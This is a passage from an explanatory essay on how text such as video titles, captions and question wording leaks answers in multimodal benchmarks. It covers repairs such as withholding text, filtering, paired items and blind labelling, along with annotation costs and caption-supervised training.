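If a model reliably beats chance without the video, some of the answers must be predictable from the text. The score doesn't show which answers those are or how the model predicts them.

Lucky guesses make it hard to identify the leaking questions, but the formula for titles that name the class, *s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*, can be used to estimate how many there are. Here *s* is the share of questions that the model can answer from the text, and *k* is the number of options. On EgoSchema, which has five options, a score of 47.6% implies that *s* is 34.5%. The other 13 points would be luck, so more than a quarter of the model's correct answers would be guesses. This estimate is rough, because a model can often rule out some options without knowing the answer.

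Asking a model the same question several times reveals some lucky guesses, as it did in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, but not if the model always makes the same guess. For example, a model that answers "no" by default will get some yes/no questions right on every attempt. Using several models has the same weakness, since they may all tend to pick the option that sounds most sensible.

A model may also recall an answer from the question alone if it saw the benchmark's questions and answers during training. Piercy and colleagues did not attribute their results to memorisation, because companies don't disclose what their models trained on. Lee and colleagues expected less memorisation in KMMMU because many of its questions came from scanned exam papers instead of public websites, but they couldn't rule it out.

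Two findings suggest that memorisation isn't the main cause. Simple rules, which can't remember anything, beat chance on all six benchmarks in the November study. The team picked the best of five rules for each benchmark, which slightly exaggerates what one rule could do. In the audit of 115 benchmarks, the newer ones could be solved from text alone more often, even though the older ones had had more time to enter training data. Neither finding rules out memorisation of particular questions. To test this directly, one could write new questions in the same style after a model's training has ended and check whether its blind score falls.

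A model may also answer from real-world regularities. For example, people who sit down with a notebook and a coffee often write something, and some causes of traffic accidents are far more common than others. Korkut and colleagues partly attribute MM-AU's high blind scores to repetition, since one form of answer is correct 234 times in the dataset. But a model that was never trained on MM-AU couldn't exploit that repetition. Either that answer describes a common cause of accidents, or the models' training data included the dataset.

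Relying on such knowledge is less of a defect in MMMU than in a test of perception, because MMMU is meant to test expert knowledge as well as the reading of images. Song and colleagues similarly accept that a knowledge benchmark could be exempt from the text level of their audit. With accident videos, a model that names the usual cause will often be right, but it will fail on unusual accidents, where someone would most need it to use the footage.

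## How can a leaking benchmark be repaired?

The right repair depends on whether the task needs the leaking text. A sound-recognition benchmark doesn't need titles, so designers can withhold them. When the leaking text is a question about a video, designers can't withhold it and must instead remove the questions that a model can answer without the video, or pair each question with two videos that require different answers. Pairing gives the strongest protection because a model that relies on the text alone can't get both answers right, but good pairs take work to find or make.

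### Withholding the text

A tester can withhold titles by running the model on only the sound and frames, and report that score next to the score with titles. For the AudioSet study by McKinzie and colleagues, the scores would be 43.7 mAP without titles and 49.4 mAP with them. Removing the whole title is safer than deleting only the label words, because YouTube-8M titles gave away many labels even without those words.

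*DataVista* (2026), a benchmark about videos that present data, reports scores with and without subtitles. Given 50 frames from each video, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 68.2% of the questions correctly without subtitles and 71.7% with them. Subtitles transcribe the video's speech, so the 3.5-point difference doesn't measure a leak, but it does show how much the text contributes. The benchmark's overall figure of 70.0% pools the two conditions, so it doesn't show that contribution.

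Both scores come from the same items, so the tester can also compare the model's answers item by item. Suppose that, out of 1,000 clips, a model gets 100 right only with the title and 40 right only without it. Titles raise its accuracy by 6 points, but they also mislead it on 40 clips. McNemar's test, which uses only the 140 clips where the result changed, shows that a difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. *Accuracy Without Grounding* (Lee, 2026) applied this kind of test to video models, comparing their answers with the original video and with a black screen. It found that accuracy and dependence on the video could vary separately, which is a good reason to report both.

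Withholding titles from the test doesn't undo what a model learned from them in training. McKinzie's encoders, for example, had already learned from titles. Words from the title may also appear on screen. If the labels came from titles, as in YouTube-8M, only new human annotation can correct them.

### Splitting the test set

If titles stay in the input, the tester can divide the items into those whose title names the label and those whose title does not, then report a score for each group. An invented test of 1,000 clips shows why this matters:

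| | Title names the class (400 clips) | Title does not (600 clips) | All clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99% | 44% | 66% |
| Model B | 75% | 60% | 66% |

The models look equal on average, but B scores 16 points higher on clips whose titles do not name the class. If the title named the class for 600 clips instead of 400, A would score 77% and B 69%, even with both models unchanged.

Kim and Seo (2025), in *Do Modern Video-LLMs Need to Listen?*, split benchmarks in a similar way, but looked for leaks in the picture instead of the text. They gave GPT-4o the middle frame of each video, without sound, and set aside the questions it answered correctly in two separate runs. These made up about 76% of AVQA, a set of questions meant to need both sound and vision.

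| Model | All AVQA questions | The 24% that remained |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision (no sound) | 84.7% | 59.7% |
| Kim and Seo's model (with sound) | 89.4% | 70.0% |

The gap between the models is 4.7 points on the full benchmark and 10.3 points on the remaining questions. On the questions that GPT-4o could answer from one frame, the gap must be only about 3 points (roughly 93% against 96%).

Although the split reveals a difference between the two models, it doesn't explain it, and most of the 10.3 points probably don't come from hearing. Kim and Seo's model had been trained on AVQA's training questions, among other differences. When Kim and Seo trained otherwise similar models with and without sound, sound added only 0.8 points on all the questions and 1.4 on the remaining ones.

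Searching titles for label words puts paraphrases and translations of the label in the second group, so the text can still help a model there. That group also includes titles that name the wrong class, such as a siren clip with "bark" in its title. These mislead a model that relies on titles, so it is better to report them separately.

The clips may also differ in difficulty, perhaps because people name a sound in the title when it is loud and clear. Testing a model that receives only the sound can reveal this. If it scores 55% on clips whose titles name the sound and 50% on clips whose titles don't, about 5 points of another model's gap between the two groups probably come from the difference in difficulty.

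### Removing questions that text alone answers

When the text is a question, the usual repair is to run models without the video and remove what they get right. Ming, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, did this on a large scale for a benchmark about videos lasting 10 to 30 minutes:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 25,707 questions with four options each, using detailed descriptions of the videos. The wrong options came from other moments in the same video, to make them plausible.
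2. Five models answered the questions without the video or its descriptions. They were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 4 31B.
3. The team removed every question that at least three of the five answered correctly. This eliminated 19,430 questions (76%) and left 6,277.
4. At least two people watched the video for each remaining question. They checked that the question was clear, that the answer was correct and unique, and that answering required the video. The reviewers unanimously approved 2,870 questions.

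Plausible wrong options clearly weren't enough to prevent leaks, since most of the questions failed step 3.

Some good questions fail that step by luck. If the text gives no clue and each model guesses independently among four options, the chance that at least three are right is

> 10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 10.4%

The 6,277 remaining questions would then be about 90% of the good ones, so the filter would have discarded roughly 700 other good ones. The real number could be higher, because models often make the same guess. If all five models always made the same guess, the filter would discard 25% of the good questions.

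A stricter rule would catch more leaks but discard far more good questions. Removing every question that any of the five models answered correctly would discard 76% of the good questions because of lucky guesses (1 − 0.75⁵). Asking each model several times, with the options in a different order each time, would better separate lucky guesses from real clues.

The filter also left some leaks in place. On a sample of 500 Kairos questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 34.6% from the text alone, compared with 25% for guessing. It scored 54.8% on Video-MME and 37.4% on LVBench, which also have four options per question. Ming and colleagues describe Kairos as the cleanest benchmark in their comparison, but the difference between Kairos and LVBench is small enough to be due to chance.

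Leaks remain partly because the filter can keep a question even if two of the five models can answer it. Gemini was one of the five, so the filter had already removed many questions it could answer. A strong model from outside the group would be a fairer check, and might score higher than 34.6%.

### Difficulty, coverage and fairness

Filtering makes a benchmark harder for reasons unrelated to the leak. It removes some questions that test vision well but happen to have a predictable answer, as with many of those that Brown and colleagues pruned from VSI-Bench. It also tends to keep questions with a wrong answer key, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. Human review after filtering is therefore especially important. The Kairos reviewers rejected 54% of the questions that had passed the filter, though that figure isn't broken down into wrong answers and other faults.

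A filter can also reverse a clue. If it removes every question where the most sensible-sounding option is right, that option is always wrong in the questions that remain. Something like this happened in Song and colleagues' benchmark, where one of the screening models scored 1.4% without the video. On a four-option test, someone who avoided such a model's choice and picked at random among the other three would score about 33%.

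Repairs can also reduce a benchmark's coverage. Kairos divides its questions among 17 abilities, and one of them ended up with 14 questions and another with only 5. Of the 21 models tested, 17 got all five right, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest overall score, missed one, so these scores are not a useful measure of that ability. Similarly, Kim and Seo's filter removed about 80% of TempCompass, a benchmark about changes over time. It left 324 questions, so a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 5 points.

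Filtering also puts the models used as filters at a disadvantage, because it removes questions they answer correctly and keeps ones they get wrong. Three of the five models used to filter Kairos also appear on its leaderboard. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, still came first with 59.0%, though it may have benefited because a related model wrote the questions.

There is little evidence about how much using a model to filter questions affects its score. *Does Local Video Understanding Transfer Across Encounters?* (2026) examined a different kind of involvement, in which Gemini helped settle the answers to 322 questions. It estimated that this added about 1.5 points to the Gemini models' accuracy, compared with their lead of 22.1 points over the best open model. Designers can avoid the issue by leaving the filter models off the leaderboard or marking their scores.

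### Pairing items with the same text

Pairing videos prevents a text-only model from scoring, and no text has to be removed. *A Shortcut-aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili and colleagues, 2025) matches each video with a very similar one that has the opposite answer to the same question. For example, one clip might show a person opening a rice cooker and the other might show the person closing it. A model sees one video at a time and earns credit only if it gets both right.

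If a benchmark pairs questions that have the same text but opposite answers, a model that always gives the same answer to the same text gets exactly one question in each pair right. It scores 50% on single questions but zero on pairs, where both answers must be right. Random guessing scores 25% on pairs.

In June 2025, people scored 92.9% on Minimal Video Pairs and the best open model scored 40.2%. In November 2026, *V-JEPA-LM* (Kim, Kim and Choi, 2026) reported 58.1% for its best model. The best of the other open models it tested, PLM-8B, scored 49.0%, and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 41.8%. The V-JEPA-LM training data included many similar contrasts, such as a clip played forwards and backwards with opposite answers, so practice with the format may explain part of the lead. All of these models have at most about eight billion parameters, and the scores don't show how well the strongest current models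 would do.

A newer benchmark, *TwinPast* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the strongest models can solve such pairs. Models can often use the last few frames of a video to answer a question about earlier events. To address this, *TwinPast* uses 350 pairs of videos with different beginnings but the same ending, question and options. Some of the material came from Minimal Video Pairs.

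| Model and input | Single answers correct | Both correct | Both reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, text only | 42.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-Flash, text only | 43.6% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, 64 frames | 60.0% | 34.0% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-Flash, 64 frames | 66.9% | 42.6% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, whole video | 95.1% | 91.4% | 0.0% |
| People, with replay | 93.4% | 88.3% | 0.3% |

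Without video, Qwen3-VL-8B got 43% of the single questions right but no pairs, while DeepSeek-Flash solved a few pairs because its answers varied from run to run. The last column shows that those few were luck. In a reversed pair, the model gives each video the other's answer, and random variation produces reversed pairs as often as correct ones. Subtracting reversed pairs from correct ones leaves DeepSeek-Flash with about zero without video and 39 points with 64 frames.

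Pairing only protects against clues in the part that both items share. In Khatiwada's Nepali benchmark, for example, the shared photos did not reveal the label, but the captions' punctuation did. Yang and colleagues checked for the equivalent problem in their videos by covering the part of the picture that determines the answer. Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash's score fell from 82.9% to 12.0% of pairs, while covering an equally large area elsewhere only lowered it to 81.7%. This is good evidence that the model was not relying on an accidental difference between the videos.

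The same idea could work for AudioSet titles. A ten-hour video of barking dogs probably has some quiet stretches, so a designer could take one excerpt with a bark and one without, both with the same title. The excerpts without the labeled sound could come from the many clips that AudioSet's raters rejected.

### An early version with memes

*The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020), from Facebook AI, was an influential early use of such contrasts. Its dataset of memes was designed to test hate speech detection that requires both the picture and the words. In the paper's example, the sentence "love the way you smell today" is harmless over a picture of roses but mean over a picture of a skunk.

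Annotators first rebuilt real memes with licensed photos and rated them for hatefulness. For each hateful meme, they then looked for a replacement image and a replacement text that would each make it harmless. The team called these harmless versions benign confounders. Annotators spent an average of 27 minutes on each of the 10,000 memes in the finished dataset.

The test set had this composition:

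| Type of meme | Share | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful only through the combination | 40% | hateful |
| Hateful through the image or text alone | 10% | hateful |
| Harmless after a change of image | 20% | not hateful |
| Harmless after a change of text | 20% | not hateful |
| Other harmless memes | 10% | not hateful |

The best model that combined images and text was 69.5% accurate, compared with 84.7% for people. A text-only model still reached 62.8%, well above the 50% expected from guessing.

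The design lets a text-only model score up to 80% if each meme with a changed image shares its text with one hateful meme. These pairs make up 40% of the test, and the model gets one meme in each pair right. It could get the other 60% of the test right. Kiela and colleagues also scored each meme separately. Requiring a correct answer for both members of a pair would have stopped the text-only model from earning credit on that 40%.

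The replacement texts may have added a new clue to the label. *Detecting Hate Speech in Multi-modal Memes* (2020) reports that most of the texts that made a meme harmless simply described the picture. A model could learn to label memes with plain descriptions as harmless without using the picture.

The later test sets may also be unfair to a model called VisualBERT. *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020) reports that these sets included extra confounders chosen because VisualBERT got them wrong. A low score for VisualBERT on those memes is therefore partly a result of how the team selected them.

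### What should the documentation state?

A short statement in a benchmark's documentation would answer most questions about leaks before anyone trains a model. For an invented sound benchmark, it could look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Text the model receives | None. Titles and tags are in a separate file, for audits only. |
| How the designers found candidates | They searched video titles for the name of each sound. |
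| What annotators saw | The sound and frames, but no title or other metadata. |
| Text-only score | 31 mAP from titles, using a fine-tuned multilingual language model. Chance is 0.6, and the best sound model scores 40. |
| Filtering | None. |

The first entry should name the exact fields, since "Flickr captions" could mean titles alone or titles, descriptions and tags together. The second and third entries belong together, because hiding titles from annotators doesn't remove the leakage caused by searching for items by title. AudioSet's paper describes both the search and the annotation, so outsiders can work out how its titles came to match its labels.

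Designers should report the text-only score with the model's name and the date, since a stronger model may find more clues later. If they removed questions, they should also state the rule, the models they used and how many questions each category lost.

Outsiders can't always measure a benchmark's text-only score themselves. Song and colleagues counted 605 video benchmarks from the past five years and found public data for only 342. For the other 263, readers depend on the designers to measure and publish the score.

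## When is cheap web text worth using despite the leak?

Web text is usually worth using for training, because it costs almost nothing and gives away no answers if the model doesn't receive it at test time. It is riskier as a source of labels, and riskier still as a test input. The alternative is to pay people for labels, so the choice depends first on what those labels cost.

### The price of one accepted clip

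Sigurdsson, Russakovsky and colleagues (2016), in *Much Ado About Time*, timed workers on Mechanical Turk who watched videos of household activities and ticked the activities they saw. The videos averaged 30 seconds and played at double speed. With *Q* questions per video, the time in seconds was about

> *T* = 14.1 + 1.15*Q*

The workers earned $0.40 for about 150 seconds of work, or $9.60 an hour.

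AudioSet clips last ten seconds. If a rater hears one at normal speed and answers three questions (about the suggested sound, speech and music), a rating takes 10 + 3 × 1.15 = 13.45 seconds and costs 3.6 cents. Three ratings cost about 11 cents. Since only 41% of the candidates from metadata search passed, the price of one accepted clip is

> 3 × 3.6 cents / 0.41 ≈ 26 cents

If the first two raters always agreed, making a third unnecessary, the price would be about 17 cents.

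More recent prices give similar results. *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) reports a cost of $432, including Mechanical Turk's fee, for 10,800 image judgements, or 4 cents each. In *CoTTAGE* (2026), workers rated the naturalness of sound clips without seeing the text used to generate them. They earned $0.40 for rating ten clips and a control clip, which is also 4 cents per useful rating. At that price, an accepted AudioSet clip would cost 29 cents.

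Detailed annotation takes far more time and money. In *AVSCap* (2026), captioning a video took about 20 minutes and cost $4. For *RoboGaze* (2026), annotators marked events to a tenth of a second, and 914 clips took 456 hours.

The price per accepted clip also depends heavily on how many candidates pass. At 11 cents per candidate, an accepted clip would cost 12 cents for the Kinetics action "busking", which has a pass rate of 92%, and $54 for "opening letter", which has a pass rate of 0.2%. Kay and colleagues therefore checked each class after workers had judged 20 clips, and typically began by dropping classes in which fewer than half had passed. They also removed about 20% of accepted clips because they came from the same video as another clip, then a further 15% as near-duplicates, which raises the price per published clip by almost half.

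At 26 cents each, the 18,649 labelled clips McKinzie's team used for training would cost about $4,900, and their 17,065 test clips about $4,500. Labelling their 1.74 million pretraining clips would cost about $460,000. Free titles therefore save a lot of money on a large training set, but not much on a test set.

### What the two teams said about cost

McKinzie and colleagues defended their use of titles partly by arguing that titles are abundant and much cheaper than human annotation. This is a good argument for using titles in pretraining, where they let the team train on 1.74 million clips without using their labels. But it is a poor reason to give the model titles during testing, because the test clips already had human labels and adding titles saved no annotation.

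Wang and colleagues, who added titles back to YouTube-8M, were more worried about which videos the dataset contains. The dataset's builders had favoured videos that Google's annotation system could label precisely, largely from text and user behaviour. Wang and colleagues argued that videos with clear text probably also have clear pictures and sound. If so, models should do substantially worse on randomly chosen YouTube videos, though the team didn't test this.

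They saw only one obvious way to remove this bias, which was to collect high-quality annotations for random videos, and they called this "unpalatably expensive". In the meantime, they suggested a cheaper check that compares models on high-confidence and low-confidence videos, which researchers could do if Google published its system's confidence in each label.

Having people watch the full dataset would be too expensive, as the objection says. The shortest videos last two minutes, so three people watching one at double speed would need three minutes in total, which costs 48 cents at $9.60 an hour. Even if all seven million videos were that short, the viewing time alone would cost about $3.4 million. But measuring the bias requires only a sample, and watching 2,400 of the shortest videos would cost about $1,150.

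### Three uses of the same text

A title can influence a test score in three ways. For a benchmark that counts right and wrong answers, the score is

> score = share of test items for which *f*(*x*; *θ*) = *y*

where *x* is what the model receives, *θ* is what it learned in training and *y* is the label.

| Use of the text | What it changes | Example | Can the model read the answer during the test? |
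|---|---|---|---|
| Training signal | *θ* | A model learns to match photos with their captions | No |
| Source of labels | *y*, and which items are in the dataset | YouTube-8M | No |
| Input at test time | *x* | AudioSet models given titles | Yes |

When text is used only for training, the model's parameters *θ* are fixed before the test begins, and the model never sees the title of a new clip. If a test clip was also in the training data, however, the model may have memorised its title. Bad titles can still teach the model wrong associations, but these will usually lower its score on a test that relies on the sound.

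Using text as a source of labels doesn't give the model the answer either, but the labels can be wrong. A clip called "Dogs Barking for 10 Hours" may be labelled "Bark" during a silent stretch, and a bark in a clip called "Sunday afternoon" may go unlabelled. If the dataset's builder keeps only items whose text names a class, the second clip will be left out.

*Evaluation Sovereignty in Metadata-Driven Classification* (Vasquez, 2026) shows how much a model's score can depend on the choice of test labels. Vasquez trained models to assign subjects to scientific records, using the catalogue's own labels. Tested against more labels from the catalogue, the models had an F1 score of up to about 0.64 for broad subjects. On 1,000 random records that Vasquez reviewed by hand, the score was about 0.37. For narrow subjects it fell from 0.54 to 0.03, but Vasquez had also switched to a stricter scoring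 method. Only one person reviewed the records, so some of the disagreement may also come from the new labels.

Selecting images by their text can also make a dataset more varied than letting people choose them. Shirali and Hardt explain that if selection depends only on the text, then

> P(image | text, selected) = P(image | text)

When photos are selected by caption alone, an unusual photo is as likely to enter the dataset as a typical one with the same caption. People who select by looking at the photos may keep only the typical ones. Selecting by caption still favours things that people mention in captions.

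Shirali and Hardt also took a precaution that other builders could copy. They removed images in which the class name was legible, about 1.1% of the total. Otherwise, a model could have read the label in the picture even without a caption.

### Captions in training, none in the test

Fang and colleagues used web text carefully to study why CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images, was so robust to changes in the test photos. CLIP loses about 6 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newer test set built to resemble the original ImageNet test set, while models trained on ImageNet typically lose 12.

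The team measured effective robustness, which compares a model with ordinary ImageNet models of the same accuracy:

> effective robustness = accuracy on the new test − accuracy expected from an ordinary model with the same ImageNet score

For example, an ordinary model that scores 75% on ImageNet should score about 63% on ImageNetV2. A model that scores 75% on ImageNet and 69% on ImageNetV2 has an effective robustness of 6 points.

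The obvious explanation was that captions teach a model more than class labels do. Researchers could test this on ImageNet-Captions, whose photos have both. They trained one set of models to match the photos with their captions and another to predict the photos' classes, then tested both sets on photos without captions.

Models trained on the same images with and without captions lost about the same amount of accuracy on most of the new tests, so captions made no clear difference to robustness. Neither kind came close to OpenAI's CLIP.

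They did make a difference to accuracy, and it was a bad one:

| Training text for each photo | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Title | 26.2% |
| Title, description and tags | 31.5% |
| Class name in a set phrase, such as "A photo of a drake" | 50.5% |
| None (ordinary training with class labels) | 48.7% |

The combined text contains the class name for nearly all the photos, yet the class name alone worked much better, apparently because the other words interfered. Text that badly leaks the label when included in a model's test input can therefore still be a mediocre training signal.

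The second experiment used YFCC-15M, the 14.8 million Flickr photos whose captions the team had searched for class names. CLIP models trained on it do show extra robustness. To find out whether they need the captions, the team trained a model in three steps:

1. Train it on the photos alone with SimCLR, a method that teaches a model to recognise altered versions of the same image.
2. Label each photo whose text names exactly one ImageNet class, then discard the other photos and all the text.
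3. Train the model further on these labelled photos.

The labelled collection, called YFCC-Classification, has 1.7 million photos. It is very uneven, with 280,351 photos in the largest class and one in the smallest. Even so, the resulting model did almost as well as CLIP:

| Training | ImageNet | Average on the changed tests |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with all photos and captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Photos alone, then labels from captions | 35.7% | 18.8% |

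The model's effective robustness was also similar to CLIP's. Text still contributed by supplying the labels, but a crude word search was enough to extract them. Mistakes in those labels couldn't corrupt the test results, because the team tested the model on ImageNet and related datasets, which had their own labels.

Fang and colleagues also tried more than a hundred wordings of the class names given to CLIP, and several other training methods that match pairs as CLIP's does, but none of these explained the robustness. Earlier research had found that adding more images of the same kind doesn't raise effective robustness. The team concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from the variety of its training images. Captions help indirectly, because they let researchers assemble a varied collection without paying anyone to label it.

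### Later replies

Later studies mostly support this conclusion. Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *Caption supervision enables robust learners*, also assigned labels by searching captions for class names. They found that ordinary image classifiers trained on these labels can be more robust than CLIP-style models trained on the same data.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained CLIP and DINO, a method that uses no text, on the same 10 million images. (Ludwig Schmidt is an author of both this study and Fang's, so it isn't a fully independent check.) They then trained a simple classifier on each model's features:

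| Test | CLIP (captions) | DINO (no text) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8% | 66.4% |
| ImageNetV2 | 53.0% | 53.5% |
| Car models | 74.7% | 54.1% |
| Bird species | 52.3% | 43.0% |
| Flower species | 78.7% | 80.7% |

Captions made no difference to the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2, but they helped a great deal with cars and birds. This is probably because captions often name the exact car model or bird species, which teaches a network to notice small differences between similar things. The benefit evidently doesn't extend to every fine-grained task, since DINO, which trains without captions, was slightly better on flowers.

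*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) partly disagrees with Fang's team. It found CLIP slightly but consistently more robust than ordinary classifiers on more varied images, including sketches and paintings. The paper suggests that rich captions may be the reason, and notes that ImageNet-Captions consists mostly of natural photos. Captions may therefore add some robustness when the images are varied, but their effect looks much smaller than that of the images.

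### A small test set with blind labels

These results support training on plentiful web text and spending the annotation budget on a small test set. The test items should be a random sample of the material the model is meant to handle. People should label them without seeing the titles, and the model shouldn't receive the titles either.

The sample can be small because its margin of error depends on the number of test items, not on the size of the training set. The formula for how many titles to read also gives the number of test items needed, which is about 2,400 for a margin of two percentage points.

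Titles are still informative in a random sample, but the selection process no longer exaggerates how well they match the labels. On the invented platform where 2.4% of clips contain a bark and 17% of those have "bark" in the title, a random sample of 2,400 clips would include about 57 with a bark, and about ten of those would have the word in the title. In the dataset built by searching titles, every clip labelled "Bark" had the word in its title.

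A random clip costs more to label than one found by search, because there is no title to indicate which sound to ask about. By Sigurdsson's formula, a rater would need about ten minutes to check a clip for all 527 AudioSet sounds. With three raters, labeling would cost $4.93 per clip, or roughly $12,000 for the whole test set. This is more than the $4,900 for the 18,649 training clips in McKinzie's study, but far less than the $460,000 for the 1.74 million pretraining clips.

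Grouping the questions would reduce labeling time. Sigurdsson and colleagues covered 157 activities with 52 main questions, such as whether someone was handling a book, and asked for details only after a yes. Workers who saw all 52 at once, with several people's answers combined, found 76.7% of the known labels in 3.8 minutes per video. When workers answered one question per viewing, they found 66.7% in 7.1 minutes. About 84% of the reported labels were right under both methods, so neither would produce a fully correct answer key.

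A random sample also measures rare sounds poorly. A sound present in one clip in a thousand would appear only two or three times among 2,400, too few for a useful average precision. The test can estimate how often a model's top answer is right, but not its mAP over hundreds of rare classes. Designers still have to search for examples of those classes, and they should report the results separately.

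Some sound datasets already divide their effort this way. *LEAD Dataset* (2024) describes FSDnoisy18k as combining a small amount of clean data with a large amount of noisy data. *Auto-AEG* (2026) builds its data automatically but bases its test answers on human listening. Three volunteers independently labelled every test candidate from scratch, and a senior annotator settled disagreements about timing.

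*RealDESED* (2026), a benchmark of household sounds, showed annotators the scene descriptions and sound tags that came with each recording, as guidance that might be incomplete or wrong. A tag can help an annotator identify a faint noise, but it can also influence the label, so anyone who later gives those tags to a model should expect an inflated score.

### Labels proposed by a model

A third option is to have a model label the items. Zverev, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *VGGSounder*, used models to help relabel the 15,446 test clips of VGGSound, a YouTube dataset with 309 classes of sound. The original labels allowed only one class per clip, although most clips contain several. The team worked as follows:

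1. Four experts labelled a random set of clips, extended until it covered every class. It ended up with 417.
2. The team combined several models' predictions with a hand-written rule, and adjusted the combination until it found 93% of the experts' labels. This took an average of 30 proposals per clip.
3. Mechanical Turk workers marked each proposal as audible, visible, both or neither. They could also add classes that the models had missed.
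4. Every batch of 20 clips included two from the expert set. If a worker did very badly on those, other workers did the batch again.

The models helped shorten the list of questions, but they couldn't replace the workers. If a clip has three correct labels, at least 27 of its 30 proposals are wrong. Stronger models may need fewer proposals, and a designer can check whether they do against a similar expert set.

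Even with 30 proposals, a rater would need only about 45 seconds per clip by Sigurdsson's formula, compared with ten minutes for all 527 AudioSet sounds. Labelling 2,400 clips with three raters would cost about $850 instead of $12,000. But raters may overlook a sound that no model proposed. The test may then favour the models that made the proposals, because sounds those models miss are less likely to be in the answer key.

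It also matters whether the labelling model is given the title. The main description of VGGSounder's proposals doesn't mention titles, but Google's system for YouTube-8M did use them. A modern model that receives a title with each clip could bring back the same problem, because its labels may partly repeat the text while looking like independent judgements of the sound.

A designer can test for this by running the labelling model with and without titles, then having people who don't see the titles listen to the clips whose labels change. Suppose the model adds "Bark" to 50 clips only when given their titles. If the listeners hear a bark in 5 of them, the model is mostly copying the titles, whereas if they hear one in 45, the titles are helping it find real barks. Even then, the answer key would be more complete for clips with informative titles, so leaving titles out is safer for a test set.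 For a training set, the 45 extra correct labels may well be worth the 5 mistakes.
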